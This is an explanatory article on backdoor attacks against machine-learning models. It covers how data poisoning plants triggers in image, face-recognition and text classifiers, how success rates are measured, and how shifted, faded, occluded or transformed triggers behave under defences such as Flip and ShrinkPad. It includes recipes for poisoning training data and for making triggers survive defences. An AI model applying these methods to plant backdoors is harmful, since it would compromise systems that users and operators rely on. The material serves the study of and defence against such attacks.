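# How backdoor attacks respond to partial, faded and transformed triggers

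## What a backdoor trigger is and how its tolerance is measured

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a pair of glasses on a face or a sentence in a film review. Attackers usually install the backdoor by data poisoning, slipping doctored examples into the training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, distinguishes backdoors from indiscriminate poisoning, which raises a model's overall error, and from targeted poisoning, which makes the model fail on a few specific, unaltered inputs. With a backdoor, the attacker can decide long after training which inputs the model will get wrong, by adding the trigger to them.

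Most evaluations test a backdoored model with the exact trigger from its training data. Outside the laboratory, the trigger rarely matches so closely. Dirt may cover half of a sticker, a camera may capture it from farther away, software may resize the image, or someone may happen to type part of the trigger sentence. A backdoor's tolerance is how much the trigger can change in such ways and still activate it. Measuring tolerance takes care because experiments that look alike can measure different things.

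### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They copied a random portion of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gave it a wrong label. They had first checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. Then they retrained an ordinary network on the original and altered images together. Training reduces a network's error, and on the altered copies the bright pixel predicts the label while the shape of the digit does not. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of the digits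 with the bright pixel.

BadNets repeated the attack on traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and the network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The photographed note cannot have matched the digital square pixel for pixel, so this was a small test of tolerance, though it used only one photograph.

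For text, Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a recurrent network, which processes text word by word, to sort 10,000 film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" into some negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. With 100 poisoned reviews (1% of the training set), the network classified about 82% of negative test reviews containing the sentence as positive. A 15-word version of the sentence raised that to about 95%. Dai and Chen put the sentence at random positions, sometimes in the middle of a phrase, so that the network would learn to react to it anywhere in a review. Any tolerance to position that this backdoor has therefore comes from its training.

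### Stamping the trigger and scoring the attack

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, give a formula for stamping a trigger onto an image:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger, x' is the stamped image and α is the opacity, a number from 0 to 1 set separately for each pixel. If α is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else, the trigger appears as an opaque patch and the rest of the image is unchanged. If α has the same small value at every pixel, the trigger appears as a faint overlay on the whole image. This is the "blend" trigger that *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses as its illustration.

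Fading a trigger and recolouring it are different changes, although both may look like weakening. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the photograph and 128 in the trigger, an opaque trigger gives 128. Fading the trigger to half opacity gives 164, because the photograph shows through. Recolouring it to half brightness while keeping it opaque gives 64. The two changes move the pixel's brightness in opposite directions, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

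The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Li and colleagues write this as the probability that C(x') = y_target given that y ≠ y_target, where C is the model, x' the triggered input and y the true label. Inputs already in the target class are excluded because, if the target is "dog", classifying a picture of a dog as a dog is not evidence that the trigger worked. If such inputs were counted, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set.

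ASR should be reported with the false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs without the planted trigger (the pattern in the poisoned training data) that still produce the target output. This rate depends heavily on the choice of inputs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies language-model agents with a backdoor that makes them leak data, uses 5,000 ordinary queries. One-word triggers had a false trigger rate of about 1%, and two-word triggers 0.2% to 0.3%. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead tests near misses, which are phrases that resemble the trigger. Because a test set may contain too few natural examples of such a phrase, the paper inserts one into every test text outside the target class and counts how many of those texts the model assigns to that class. A backdoor could have a very low false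 trigger rate on ordinary queries and a high one on near misses, since ordinary queries seldom contain anything close to the trigger.

### Changing the trigger at test time, or in training as well

Suppose a network has a backdoor triggered by a patch 8% as wide as the image. To measure its tolerance to a smaller patch, an experiment can keep the same network and stamp 6% patches on the test images. Training a new network on 6% patches and testing it on 6% patches instead measures how learnable a 6% patch is. A small patch may be learnable and still fail to activate a backdoor trained with a larger one.

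Li and colleagues left the network unchanged and altered the patch on the test images. Shifting it by two or three pixels cut ASR from 100% to below 50%. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) later measured this kind of loss with the trigger generalization gap, which is the ASR of the exact training trigger minus the average ASR of a family of other triggers, with negative values set to zero. If the exact trigger scores 98% and the others average 60%, the gap is 38 points. If the others average 99%, the gap is zero. The measure is useful to an attacker who wants many interchangeable triggers, as Feng and colleagues did. It is less useful for studying how ASR falls as the trigger changes more, because it averages over mild and severe changes and is zero whenever the other triggers work better on average than the original.

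Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) ran the largest matched experiment here in *SoK*, a systematic evaluation of trigger size, position and colour. They stamped square patches on images from three datasets, at 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, in five positions and up to three colours. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images, used four network architectures and repeated each setting five times, for a total of roughly ten thousand models. Patch size had a large effect. In one setting with the ResNet architecture, ASR rose from 40% to more than 90% when the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height, even though the larger patch covered only 0.64% of the image. With large patches, the poisoning rate had little effect.

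No single patch position or colour worked best across datasets. Corner patches worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the patch mostly had to be in the middle. On MNIST, whose digits have a black background, white corner patches did well and black ones did poorly.

The jump from 40% to more than 90% compares two networks, each tested on the patch size it was trained on. It doesn't show what would happen if an 8% patch were trimmed to 6%, because no network in the experiment was trained on 8% patches and tested on 6% patches. Abad and colleagues also started from pretrained networks and retrained only some of the layers, and they found backdoors harder to plant this way than when training from scratch. This setup may account for part of the difficulty with small patches. The researchers did not vary opacity.

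Other results can be misread in the same way. Dai and Chen compared trigger sentences of 5, 10 and 15 words, but they trained a separate network for each length, so their figures don't show how a network trained on a 15-word trigger responds to only five of those words.

Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, can help show whether a table compares separately trained models or one model tested with different triggers. Changing the trigger at test time cannot affect clean accuracy, because clean images carry no trigger. In *Color Matters* (2026), a white face mask as trigger scored 91.70% and a black one 84.70% when the attack turned black hair into blond. Clean accuracy also differed, at 88.03% for white and 88.62% for black, which suggests that the models were trained separately. If so, the seven-point gap is evidence of how well models learn each colour, with some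 training noise, and not of how a backdoor trained with a black mask responds to a white one.

An experimenter can alter the trigger t before stamping it, or stamp the original t and then transform the whole picture x'. Mirroring a corner patch before stamping leaves it in its corner, whereas mirroring the stamped picture moves the patch to the opposite corner and also reverses the photographed object. Cameras, upload software and defenders act on the whole picture, and Li and colleagues define a separate measure for this case, transformation robustness, which is the ASR after the transformation. Such a transformation can also make the model less accurate on clean pictures. In one of their networks, shrinking the pictures and padding the edges lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%. A drop in ASR after a whole-picture transformation can therefore have several causes, and attributing it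 to the trigger's position or size requires an experiment that alters only the trigger.

### Reading a falloff curve

A falloff curve plots ASR against how much the trigger differs from the planted one. Strength s runs from 1 (the full planted trigger) to 0 (no trigger) and could represent, for example, opacity or the visible fraction of a patch. In the simplest account, each input has one activation threshold, the strength at which the model's prediction switches to the target. ASR at strength s is then the share of inputs whose threshold is at or below s.

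If ten images have thresholds of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, a trigger at strength 0.4 exceeds four of the thresholds, so ASR is 40%. If the ten thresholds instead run from 0.46 to 0.55 in steps of 0.01, ASR is 0% at strength 0.4 and 100% at strength 0.6.

| Trigger strength | ASR, thresholds spread from 0.05 to 0.95 | ASR, thresholds bunched from 0.46 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
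| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% |

Each of the twenty images switches abruptly, and the middle column slopes gently only because the images switch at different strengths. Toxicologists see the same pattern when each animal either survives or dies, but the death rate in a group rises smoothly with the dose because some animals are hardier than others. A gradual falloff curve is therefore not evidence that the model responds gradually to any single input. Testing for that requires varying the strength on one image at a time, preferably recording the model's score for the target class as well as the final label. The score may rise smoothly even though the label changes abruptly when the target class's score passes the highest score among the other classes.

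The table also shows that a single measurement reveals little, since the two sets of images give the same result at strength 0.5. When strength is measured in steps of 0.2, the result for the bunched images seems to drop abruptly between 0.6 and 0.4, but steps of 0.01 show several small drops close together.

All of this assumes that once an image has switched to the target class, strengthening the trigger does not switch it back. An image that is classified as the target at strength 0.5 but as its true class at 0.8 has no single threshold, and the curve can then dip as the trigger gets stronger. The assumption is plausible for opacity between zero and the level used in training. Above that level it needs checking, although ASR did not change when Li and colleagues made the grey part of their patch brighter than in training. The assumption is even less safe for a patch that has moved, since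 shifts of three pixels left and three pixels up are equally large but may have quite different effects.

The bottom of the curve is rarely zero. At strength 0 the inputs carry no trigger, and the ones that still go to the target are by definition false triggers. In terms of thresholds, these inputs have a threshold of 0. If one of the ten images already goes to the target when untouched, the curve starts at 10%, and as long as more trigger never hurts it cannot drop below that. The false trigger rate on untouched inputs is therefore the floor, and an ASR of 12% means something different above a floor of 10% than above a floor of zero. (Models can also have a ceiling below 100%, when some inputs resist even the full trigger, as nearly a tenth of the marked stop signs did.)

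The floor tends to be higher when there are few classes. With two classes, every misclassified input from outside the target class is assigned to the target, while with ten the mistakes are spread across several classes. In a two-class test, Yang and colleagues inserted their trigger sentence into reviews and gave them to a clean model, one with no backdoor. The model assigned 6.21% of the reviews to the target class, close to its ordinary error rate.

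Testing the trigger on a clean model also reveals errors that the trigger causes without a backdoor, which tests on untouched inputs miss. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, the yellow square cut a clean traffic-sign network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The effect can be far larger for text. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) covers an attack whose trigger is a writing style, and rewriting texts in that style was enough to give an ASR of over 80% on clean models. Weakening the style step by step could produce a plausible falloff curve for that attack, but most of the same curve would appear with a clean model.

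## A 3×3 patch moved, darkened, flipped and shrunk

Li and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on 32×32-pixel images from CIFAR-10. Their trigger was an opaque 3×3 square of black (brightness 0) and grey (128) pixels in the bottom right corner, covering nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. They added it to a quarter of the training images, a far larger share than the 2% or less that Abad and colleagues poisoned, and altered it only at test time.

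Before stamping the trigger, Li and colleagues padded each photograph by four pixels and cut out a random 32×32 crop, a routine way of adding variety to training data. The networks therefore saw animals and vehicles in slightly different positions during training. The trigger was always in the same corner, so the networks were never trained to respond to it elsewhere.

### Moving and recolouring the patch

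The shift of two or three pixels that cut ASR to below 50% is less than a tenth of the image's width, but it is large relative to the patch. After moving two pixels to the left, the patch still covers three of its nine original pixels, and after three it covers none. Because the patch moves in whole pixels, there are only two positions between full overlap and no overlap, too few to tell whether ASR falls along a steep slope or drops suddenly.

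Li and colleagues kept the patch in its corner and replaced its grey pixels' value of 128 with values from 0 to 255. ASR fell steeply as the pixels got darker but stayed the same as they got brighter. Distance from the original trigger can't explain this difference, because turning the pixels white changes them by 127 levels and turning them black changes them by 128.

A plausible explanation is that the networks respond to contrast. Suppose a filter subtracts the brightness of the black pixels from that of the grey ones. Its output is 128 for the planted trigger, 255 for a black-and-white version, and 64 when the grey is half as bright. If the prediction switches to the target at an output of, for example, 100, the first two patches activate the backdoor and the half-bright one does not. Each image would have its own contrast threshold, which the planted trigger exceeds for practically every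 image. Clean training images may also contribute, because many ordinary photographs have dark corners and ordinary labels, which would discourage a response to a nearly black patch. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation and left the question for later work.

### Why position matters to a convolutional network

The sensitivity to position seems odd at first because both networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so moving a pattern three pixels to the left just moves the response three pixels to the left. If the network then averages over all positions, as ResNets do, the pattern's position should not affect the output.

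In practice it does not, for two well-established reasons. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that one is the edge of the image. A layer whose output is the same size as its input centres the filter on each pixel and fills in zeros beyond the edge. With a filter five pixels wide, the outermost pixel of a row meets only three of the five filter weights, because the filter never slides far enough for the other two to reach it. A filter that relies on one of those two weights will respond to a pattern in the interior but not at that edge.

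To demonstrate this, Kayhan and van Gemert built a network with a single 5×5 filter, followed by a maximum over all positions. It learned to tell perfectly whether an identical patch was in the top left or the bottom right of an image. In deeper networks the effect extends far from the image boundary. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations at 128 pixels from the boundary, and no pixel in a CIFAR-10 image is more than 16 pixels from an edge.

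The other reason is subsampling. Many layers keep only some of their output values, such as every second one, so moving a pattern by one pixel changes which values they keep. According to *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), exact invariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the network's total subsampling factor. That factor is 60 for the InceptionResNetV2 network, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts qualifies. The ASR of a backdoor with this weakness would fall and recover at regular intervals as its trigger moved, and in one face-recognition backdoor it does so every eight pixels.

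These mechanisms may explain why the shifted patch fails, but this is still a conjecture. Abad and colleagues found that ASR varied with the patch's position and suggested that networks sometimes exploit a trigger's absolute position, but they did not isolate the cause. A corner patch looks like a strong candidate for this effect because zero-padding borders it on two sides. The filters may have learned the patch and padding together as one pattern, which no longer exists once the patch moves inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert describe a form of padding that removes the edge effect by applying every filter weight to every pixel. Training the same backdoor with that padding would show how much of the sensitivity to position comes from the edges.

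### Flipping and shrinking the whole picture

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot move it deliberately, but can transform the whole picture before the network classifies it. Li and colleagues tried two such transformations. Flip mirrors the picture, including the patch, from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture by a few pixels and pads it back to full size with black borders of random width. ShrinkPad-4 reduces the picture to 28×28 pixels and places it at a random position in a 32×32 frame.

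For these tests the patch was black and white instead of black and grey, and the target class was "deer". Li and colleagues also tested a blended attack, which used the same square at 20% opacity, and a label-consistent attack, which added a faint, symmetrical trigger only to images already in the target class. These images kept their correct labels, so they looked less suspicious. The label-consistent attack altered far fewer images, a quarter of a single class.

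| Attack and network | ASR, no transformation | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, VGG-19 | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Patch, ResNet-34 | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Blended, VGG-19 | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended, ResNet-34 | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Label-consistent, VGG-19 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent, ResNet-34 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

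Flipping seems to have disabled the patch completely, because the remaining ASR is about what ordinary errors would produce. ResNet-34 misclassified 6.4% of flipped clean pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.7% of pictures from outside the target class would be classified as "deer" without a trigger. The measured ASR was 0.8%. For VGG-19, the same estimate is 1.0%, and the measured ASR was 1.1%.

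ShrinkPad-2 can place the 30×30 picture in the 32×32 frame in nine ways, one of which puts the patch back in its original corner. An intermediate ASR of 15% or 23% may therefore be an average over placements where the attack mostly succeeds and placements where it mostly fails, rather than evidence of a half-active backdoor.

ShrinkPad-4 allows 25 placements. If they were equally likely and the patch worked whenever it returned to its corner, ASR would be at least 4%, but it was only about 1.5%. Displacement therefore cannot fully explain the low ASR. Shrinking also reduces the patch's width from three pixels to about 2.6 and mixes its brightness with that of neighbouring pixels. This damage must often disable the patch even when it is in its corner.

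The label-consistent attack survived flipping because its trigger is symmetrical about the centre line of the picture, so mirroring the picture changes neither the trigger's pattern nor its position. A symmetrical patch in a single corner would keep its pattern but move to the opposite corner.

Flipping reduced clean accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, and ShrinkPad-4 reduced it by 2.5 to 4.3. The small loss from flipping depends on the subject, because mirroring changes the meaning of some images, such as a "turn left" sign, but not others, such as a frog.

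Li and colleagues also examined how the networks processed the altered pictures, using saliency maps, which mark the pixels where small changes would most affect a class score. The marked pixels lay mainly on the trigger when it was untransformed, but on the structure of the photographed object after ShrinkPad-4. The researchers also compared the channels that contributed most to each prediction for 100 test images, and found that these were much the same for pictures with a transformed trigger as for clean pictures.

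### Noise and colour changes

Transformations that leave the trigger in place weakened the backdoor far less. In an appendix, Li and colleagues added random noise to the pictures given to ResNet-34. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 20 on the 0–255 brightness scale, the patch network's clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but ASR stayed at 100%. The appendix gives no false trigger rate for noisy pictures, so the network might have classified some of the triggered pictures as "deer" because of the noise alone.

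Random changes in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation had little effect on either measure. The patch's ASR stayed at 100%, and the lowest ASR for any attack was 92.6%, for the label-consistent trigger under the strongest brightness changes.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems inconsistent with the steep loss of ASR when the grey pixels got darker. The brightness setting multiplied each picture by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, so it brightened about as many pictures as it darkened. At its darkest, it reduced the patch's white pixels from 255 to 153 and left the black ones at 0, which preserved most of the contrast. It also darkened the surroundings, whereas the earlier test darkened only the patch.

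In another appendix, the trigger was not the square but a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern computed from a clean network to mislead it on most pictures. This trigger withstood shrinking slightly better than the square did. ShrinkPad-4 left an ASR of 12.4% on VGG-19 and 6.2% on ResNet-34. Flipping left 3.6% and 0.7%, respectively.

### Training on transformed triggers

An attacker who expects flipping and shrinking can include them in the poisoned data. Li and colleagues stamped the trigger on each image, randomly flipped the image, shrank it by up to four pixels, padded it and then trained on it. The resulting networks had an ASR of 100% for the patch under every transformation in the table, and 98.7% to 100% for the blended trigger. The sensitivity to position therefore comes from the original training recipe, which kept the trigger in one place, and is not a general property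 of backdoors.

Li and colleagues applied the same random transformations to the clean training images, so that black borders also appeared with correct labels. If only poisoned images had contained black borders, the networks might have learned the borders as a new trigger, and ShrinkPad would then have activated the backdoor by adding them.

The label-consistent attack gained less. On VGG-19, its ASR after ShrinkPad-4 rose from 3.7% to 90.9%, but its ASR on untransformed pictures fell from 95.6% to 86.0%, so the trigger had become less effective in its original form than when shrunk. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned images, since a trigger that varies more needs more examples.

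The added tolerance also extended little beyond the range used in training. Networks trained on shrinking of up to four pixels kept a high ASR when the defence shrank pictures by four pixels or fewer, but their ASR fell rapidly when it shrank them further. A defender can exploit this by shrinking pictures more than the attacker expected, though this lowers clean accuracy further.

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account of the work, focuses on attacks outside the computer. The researchers printed CIFAR-10 images with the patch on them and photographed the prints from different distances. The network trained on transformed triggers labelled all the pictures "deer", while the standard backdoor failed. The researchers used only a handful of pictures, too few to give a reliable success rate. The Post-it note in the BadNets experiment worked without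 deliberate training of this kind, possibly because road photographs already show stop signs, and any squares stuck to them, at many sizes and positions.

### Test-time transformation as a defence since 2025

Flip and ShrinkPad are fast and need no clean data, training or access to the network's weights. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) timed ShrinkPad at 3 to 5 milliseconds per image. ZIP, which degrades the image and then restores it with a diffusion model (a generative network that rebuilds damaged images), took at least about 1.4 seconds.

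ShrinkPad's protection has proved much less dependable than the early figures suggested. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) and *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) tested it against more attacks, including WaNet, whose trigger slightly warps the whole picture. The table gives the ASR that remained after ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10, with the clean accuracy of the network that had the patch backdoor.

| Evaluation | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Clean accuracy, before and after |
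|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 1.5% | 1.8% | not tested | 94.1%, 91.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 13.4% | 5.9% | 34.8% | 91.2%, 84.5% |
| Miah and Bi, ResNet-18 | 49.5% | 29.9% | 59.2% | 95.0%, 69.9% |

The experiments in these rows differ, so the rows do not show a steady decline over time. Miah and Bi used a 6×6 patch, which keeps more of its shape when it shrinks. Their 25-point loss in clean accuracy suggests that they used a harsher transformation or trained their networks on less varied crops. On a set of German traffic signs, ShrinkPad gave an average clean accuracy of only 8.2% and an average ASR of 17.3%, but a low ASR is of little value when the network misclassifies nearly every sign.

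Chen and colleagues found that increasing the padding lowered both ASR and clean accuracy. ShrinkPad does not identify which features belong to the trigger, so a transformation strong enough to destroy the trigger also damages the object.

Some triggers hardly change when the picture shrinks. The BATT attack uses rotation as its trigger, and a rotated picture is still rotated after ShrinkPad. Its ASR stayed at 100% in Chen and colleagues' tests. The attack Miah and Bi call LF places its trigger in the picture's frequency content instead of a patch, and it kept an ASR of 96.8% on CIFAR-10.

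Training on transformed triggers helped the attacker less in Chen and colleagues' tests than in the original ones. ShrinkPad reduced the attack's ASR to 13.7% on CIFAR-10 and to 56.7% on 50 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The defence may have shrunk the pictures beyond the range used in the poisoned data, but differences in training could also explain the drop.

Preventing the attacker's label is also easier than recovering the correct one. Ahlers and colleagues measured the share of triggered images that received their true label after ShrinkPad. Across seven attacks on one CIFAR-10 architecture, it ranged from 27% to 79%, and on traffic signs from 4% to 92%. If a self-driving car misreads a stop sign, a different wrong label may be no safer than the one the attacker chose.

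Newer defences mostly disturb the picture and then try to repair it. Miah and Bi compared ten transformations on 100 images and five attacks, and found that halving the picture's size and enlarging it again reduced ASR most. Unlike ShrinkPad, this returns the trigger to its original position, so it must work by destroying fine detail. Their full method enlarges the picture with a network trained to restore detail in ordinary photographs. If the predicted label does not change, it then filters out one band of frequencies at a time. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the better version left an average ASR of 7.2% with 88.2% clean accuracy. On the traffic signs, however, the 6×6 patch still had an ASR of 54.4%.

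Chen and colleagues went beyond simple preprocessing by training a second network to alter the pictures drastically. They also reassigned the meaning of the backdoored network's output classes, so the altered pictures no longer had to resemble the originals. ASR stayed below 3% for all seven attacks, including BATT, on both datasets, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than three points. The method requires a training run and unlabelled pictures similar to the original training data.

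Ahlers and colleagues use transformations to locate the backdoor inside the network. They compare a triggered image with a blurred and colour-shifted copy. They use this comparison and clean examples to estimate how the trigger shifts the network's internal activations, then subtract that shift. For the patch on CIFAR-10, the method recovered the true label of 86% of images by the tenth triggered input, compared with 67% for ShrinkPad. The method relies on a separate detector to identify the triggered inputs.

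Attackers have also adapted. Feng and colleagues developed a family of interchangeable triggers that stayed highly effective under flipping, resizing, noise, compression, partial covering and changes of brightness. Defences that only cleaned the input generally stopped less of the attack than defences that changed the network's features or training, although the latter often lowered accuracy on clean inputs more. Flipping or shrinking the input is therefore an easy way to hinder an attacker who used one fixed trigger, but it gives poor protection against one who prepared for it.

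Defenders can also use transformations to detect triggered pictures instead of disabling the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a detector that applies several common corruptions to each input and checks how the prediction changes, because triggered pictures react differently from clean ones. In Li and colleagues' results, most clean pictures lost their correct label under heavy noise while the patched ones stayed "deer", so an unusually stable label was the warning sign. Under ShrinkPad-4, the warning sign was a changed label, because most clean pictures kept their label and the patched ones lost theirs.

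## A face-recognition trigger occluded, rotated, resized and recoloured

A 3×3 patch has only nine pixels to remove and no longer overlaps its original position after a three-pixel shift, so its falloff curve has few points. A larger trigger allows finer measurements. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, took a backdoored face-recognition network that other researchers had released, altered its trigger in 18 ways and plotted ASR against the strength of each alteration. They altered only the trigger, before stamping it on the photographs, and did not retrain the network.

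### A trigger computed from the network

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, had planted this backdoor without any of the original training photographs. They started from VGG-Face, a published network that assigns a photograph to one of 2,622 people. They chose one neuron in FC6, the first of the network's three fully connected layers, and adjusted the pixels inside a square to raise that neuron's output, in one example from 0 to 107.

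Next they computed a synthetic picture for each of the 2,622 people by changing an average face until the network classified it as that person with high confidence. They retrained the layers after FC6 on these pictures, with and without the square. They kept the original labels for pictures without the square and labelled all the others as the actor A.J. Buckley.

Liu and colleagues fit the trigger pattern to an existing network, rather than picking a pattern for the network to learn, as in BadNets. They found that an arbitrary logo hardly worked with their method because it affected many neurons slightly and none strongly.

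The resulting trigger is a patterned square near the bottom right of the picture. It covers about 7% of the picture's area, so it is about 59 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. Pasquini and Böhme stamped it at an opacity of 0.7, as in the original attack.

Their main test set had 2,622 photographs, one of each person. Without the trigger, the backdoored network identified about 75% of them correctly, three percentage points below the original network. With the trigger, it assigned 89% to the target and still identified 10% correctly. Liu and colleagues had measured an ASR of 86.8% for a square trigger at this opacity. For most alterations, ASR fell steadily as the trigger changed more, and accuracy rose back towards 75%.

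### Removing parts of the trigger

Pasquini and Böhme simulated occlusion by deleting some of the trigger's pixels so that the photograph underneath showed through. Deleting all of them restored the clean photograph. Dirt or a finger over a real trigger would also add its own colours, which this experiment did not simulate.

They deleted trigger pixels at random, diagonally from the upper-left or bottom-right corner, from the middle, or from the outside. Random deletion is a useful baseline because it thins every part of the trigger equally. Deleting outer or bottom-right pixels lowered ASR about as much as deleting the same number at random, while deleting inner or upper-left pixels lowered it far more.

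A trigger's ASR therefore depends on which part is visible as well as how much. Two triggers missing different halves of their pixels can have quite different ASRs.

One possible reason is that some parts of the pattern excite the chosen neuron more than others. Pasquini and Böhme also suggest that the upper-left part matters because the trigger is at the bottom right, which makes that part the most likely to overlap the face. Deleting it weakens the trigger and uncovers some of the person's features, and both changes favour the correct identity. This explanation fits the inner part less well, because that part is no closer to the face than the average trigger pixel.

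Pasquini and Böhme repeated the experiment with an age-estimation network that Liu and colleagues had also released, whose square trigger has a different pattern. Every kind of deletion had much the same effect on this network when it removed the same number of pixels, so the parts of a square trigger don't always differ in importance. However, the curves for this network were also flatter overall, which would make any differences between the parts harder to see.

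### Rotating, resizing and moving it

Pasquini and Böhme kept the trigger's centre in place when they rotated, resized or slanted it. Their resizing therefore changed the trigger's size without moving it, whereas ShrinkPad changes both size and position. Rotation and slanting lowered ASR about equally in either direction, but shrinking the trigger lowered ASR much more than enlarging it.

Area may explain the difference. A trigger reduced to 70% of its width covers only 49% of the original square, while an enlarged one still covers all of it. Shrinking also merges neighbouring pixels, which destroys fine detail. If so, an attacker holding up a printed trigger would do worse by standing too far from the camera than by standing too close.

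Moving the trigger produced a less regular curve. ASR had a local peak at the original position and further peaks at shifts of 8 pixels, 16 pixels and so on. Moving the trigger towards the centre of the picture also raised ASR above its value at the original position.

Pasquini and Böhme suggest that the peaks could come from JPEG compression, which divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and rounds off the detail within each block. A trigger shifted by exactly eight pixels keeps its alignment with the blocks, so compression affects it as before, whereas a shift of three pixels changes the alignment.

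Their follow-up experiments count against part of this explanation. The standard procedure saved every stamped picture as a JPEG before the network classified it. When they repeated the experiments without that step, ASR was usually about half a percentage point higher, and the largest difference for shifts was 1.9 points. The final compression therefore cannot account for peaks much taller than about two points. JPEG compression could still matter, because the photographs already contained compression artefacts and the trigger that Liu and colleagues released is itself a JPEG file.

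Subsampling inside the network is another candidate, though Pasquini and Böhme did not test it. VGG-Face has five pooling layers, according to *CLEANN* (2020), a backdoor-defence paper that used the same attack. Each pooling layer in this family of networks halves the width and height of its input. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) showed that, in a network of this design, the shift that keeps a pattern aligned doubles with each pooling layer, from 2 pixels after the first to 32 after the fifth.

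A shift of eight pixels thus preserves the trigger's alignment through the third pooling layer, while a shift of three breaks it at the first layer. Alignment could matter more for this trigger than for most, because the attackers tuned its pixels to excite one neuron when the trigger is in one exact position. The same paper describes smoothed pooling, which makes networks less sensitive to shifts. If subsampling causes the peaks, they should be flatter in a face network that uses smoothed pooling.

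The design of VGG-Face may also explain why large shifts weaken the trigger. The network halves the width and height of a 224-pixel-wide picture five times, producing a 7×7 grid of features, and each neuron in FC6 has separate weights for each cell. Moving the trigger by 32 pixels shifts its features into the next cell, where the chosen neuron has different weights. A network like this can therefore be sensitive to position even without the edge effects that may explain the corner patch results.

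### Contrast, brightness and opacity

Increasing the contrast raised ASR above 89%. Brightening and darkening the trigger lowered ASR by similar amounts, whereas only darkening lowered it for the 3×3 patch. Li and colleagues changed only the patch's grey pixels, which altered its contrast, while Pasquini and Böhme changed the brightness of the whole trigger. The two results are consistent if the networks respond to the contrast within the trigger and not to its overall brightness.

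Sharpening or softening the trigger had almost no effect. Pasquini and Böhme speculate that the convolutional layers may cancel out the change, because sharpening and softening are themselves forms of linear filtering.

Raising the opacity above 0.7 also increased ASR. For this backdoor, it is therefore reasonable to use a curve in which ASR never falls as the trigger gets stronger, even beyond the opacity used in training. The attack uses a trigger computed to excite a particular neuron, and a more opaque copy should excite that neuron more, which may explain the increase.

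Liu and colleagues had already published ASRs for four opacities: 36.2% at 0.3, 59.2% at 0.5, 86.8% at 0.7 and 98.8% at full opacity. Clean accuracy also varied slightly, between 71.7% and 72.0%, so the four ASRs probably come from separately retrained networks rather than from one network tested with a fading trigger.

### Faces that go to the target without a trigger

The square trigger was always in the same position, but the position of the face varied between photographs. Pasquini and Böhme used software that locates facial features to sort the photographs into three groups, according to whether the trigger was clear of the face, touched its edge, or covered part of the edge and the mouth. ASR was clearly higher in the first group than in the other two, where it was nearly the same.

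The groups of photographs already differed when Pasquini and Böhme gave them to both networks without any trigger, so the results may not mean that a trigger works better when it doesn't overlap a face.

| Photographs without a trigger | Square's area clear of the face | Touches the edge | Covers the edge and mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, correct identity | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Original network, target identity | 0% | 0% | 0% |
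| Backdoored network, correct identity | 48% | 95% | 91% |
| Backdoored network, target identity | 32% | 3% | 6% |

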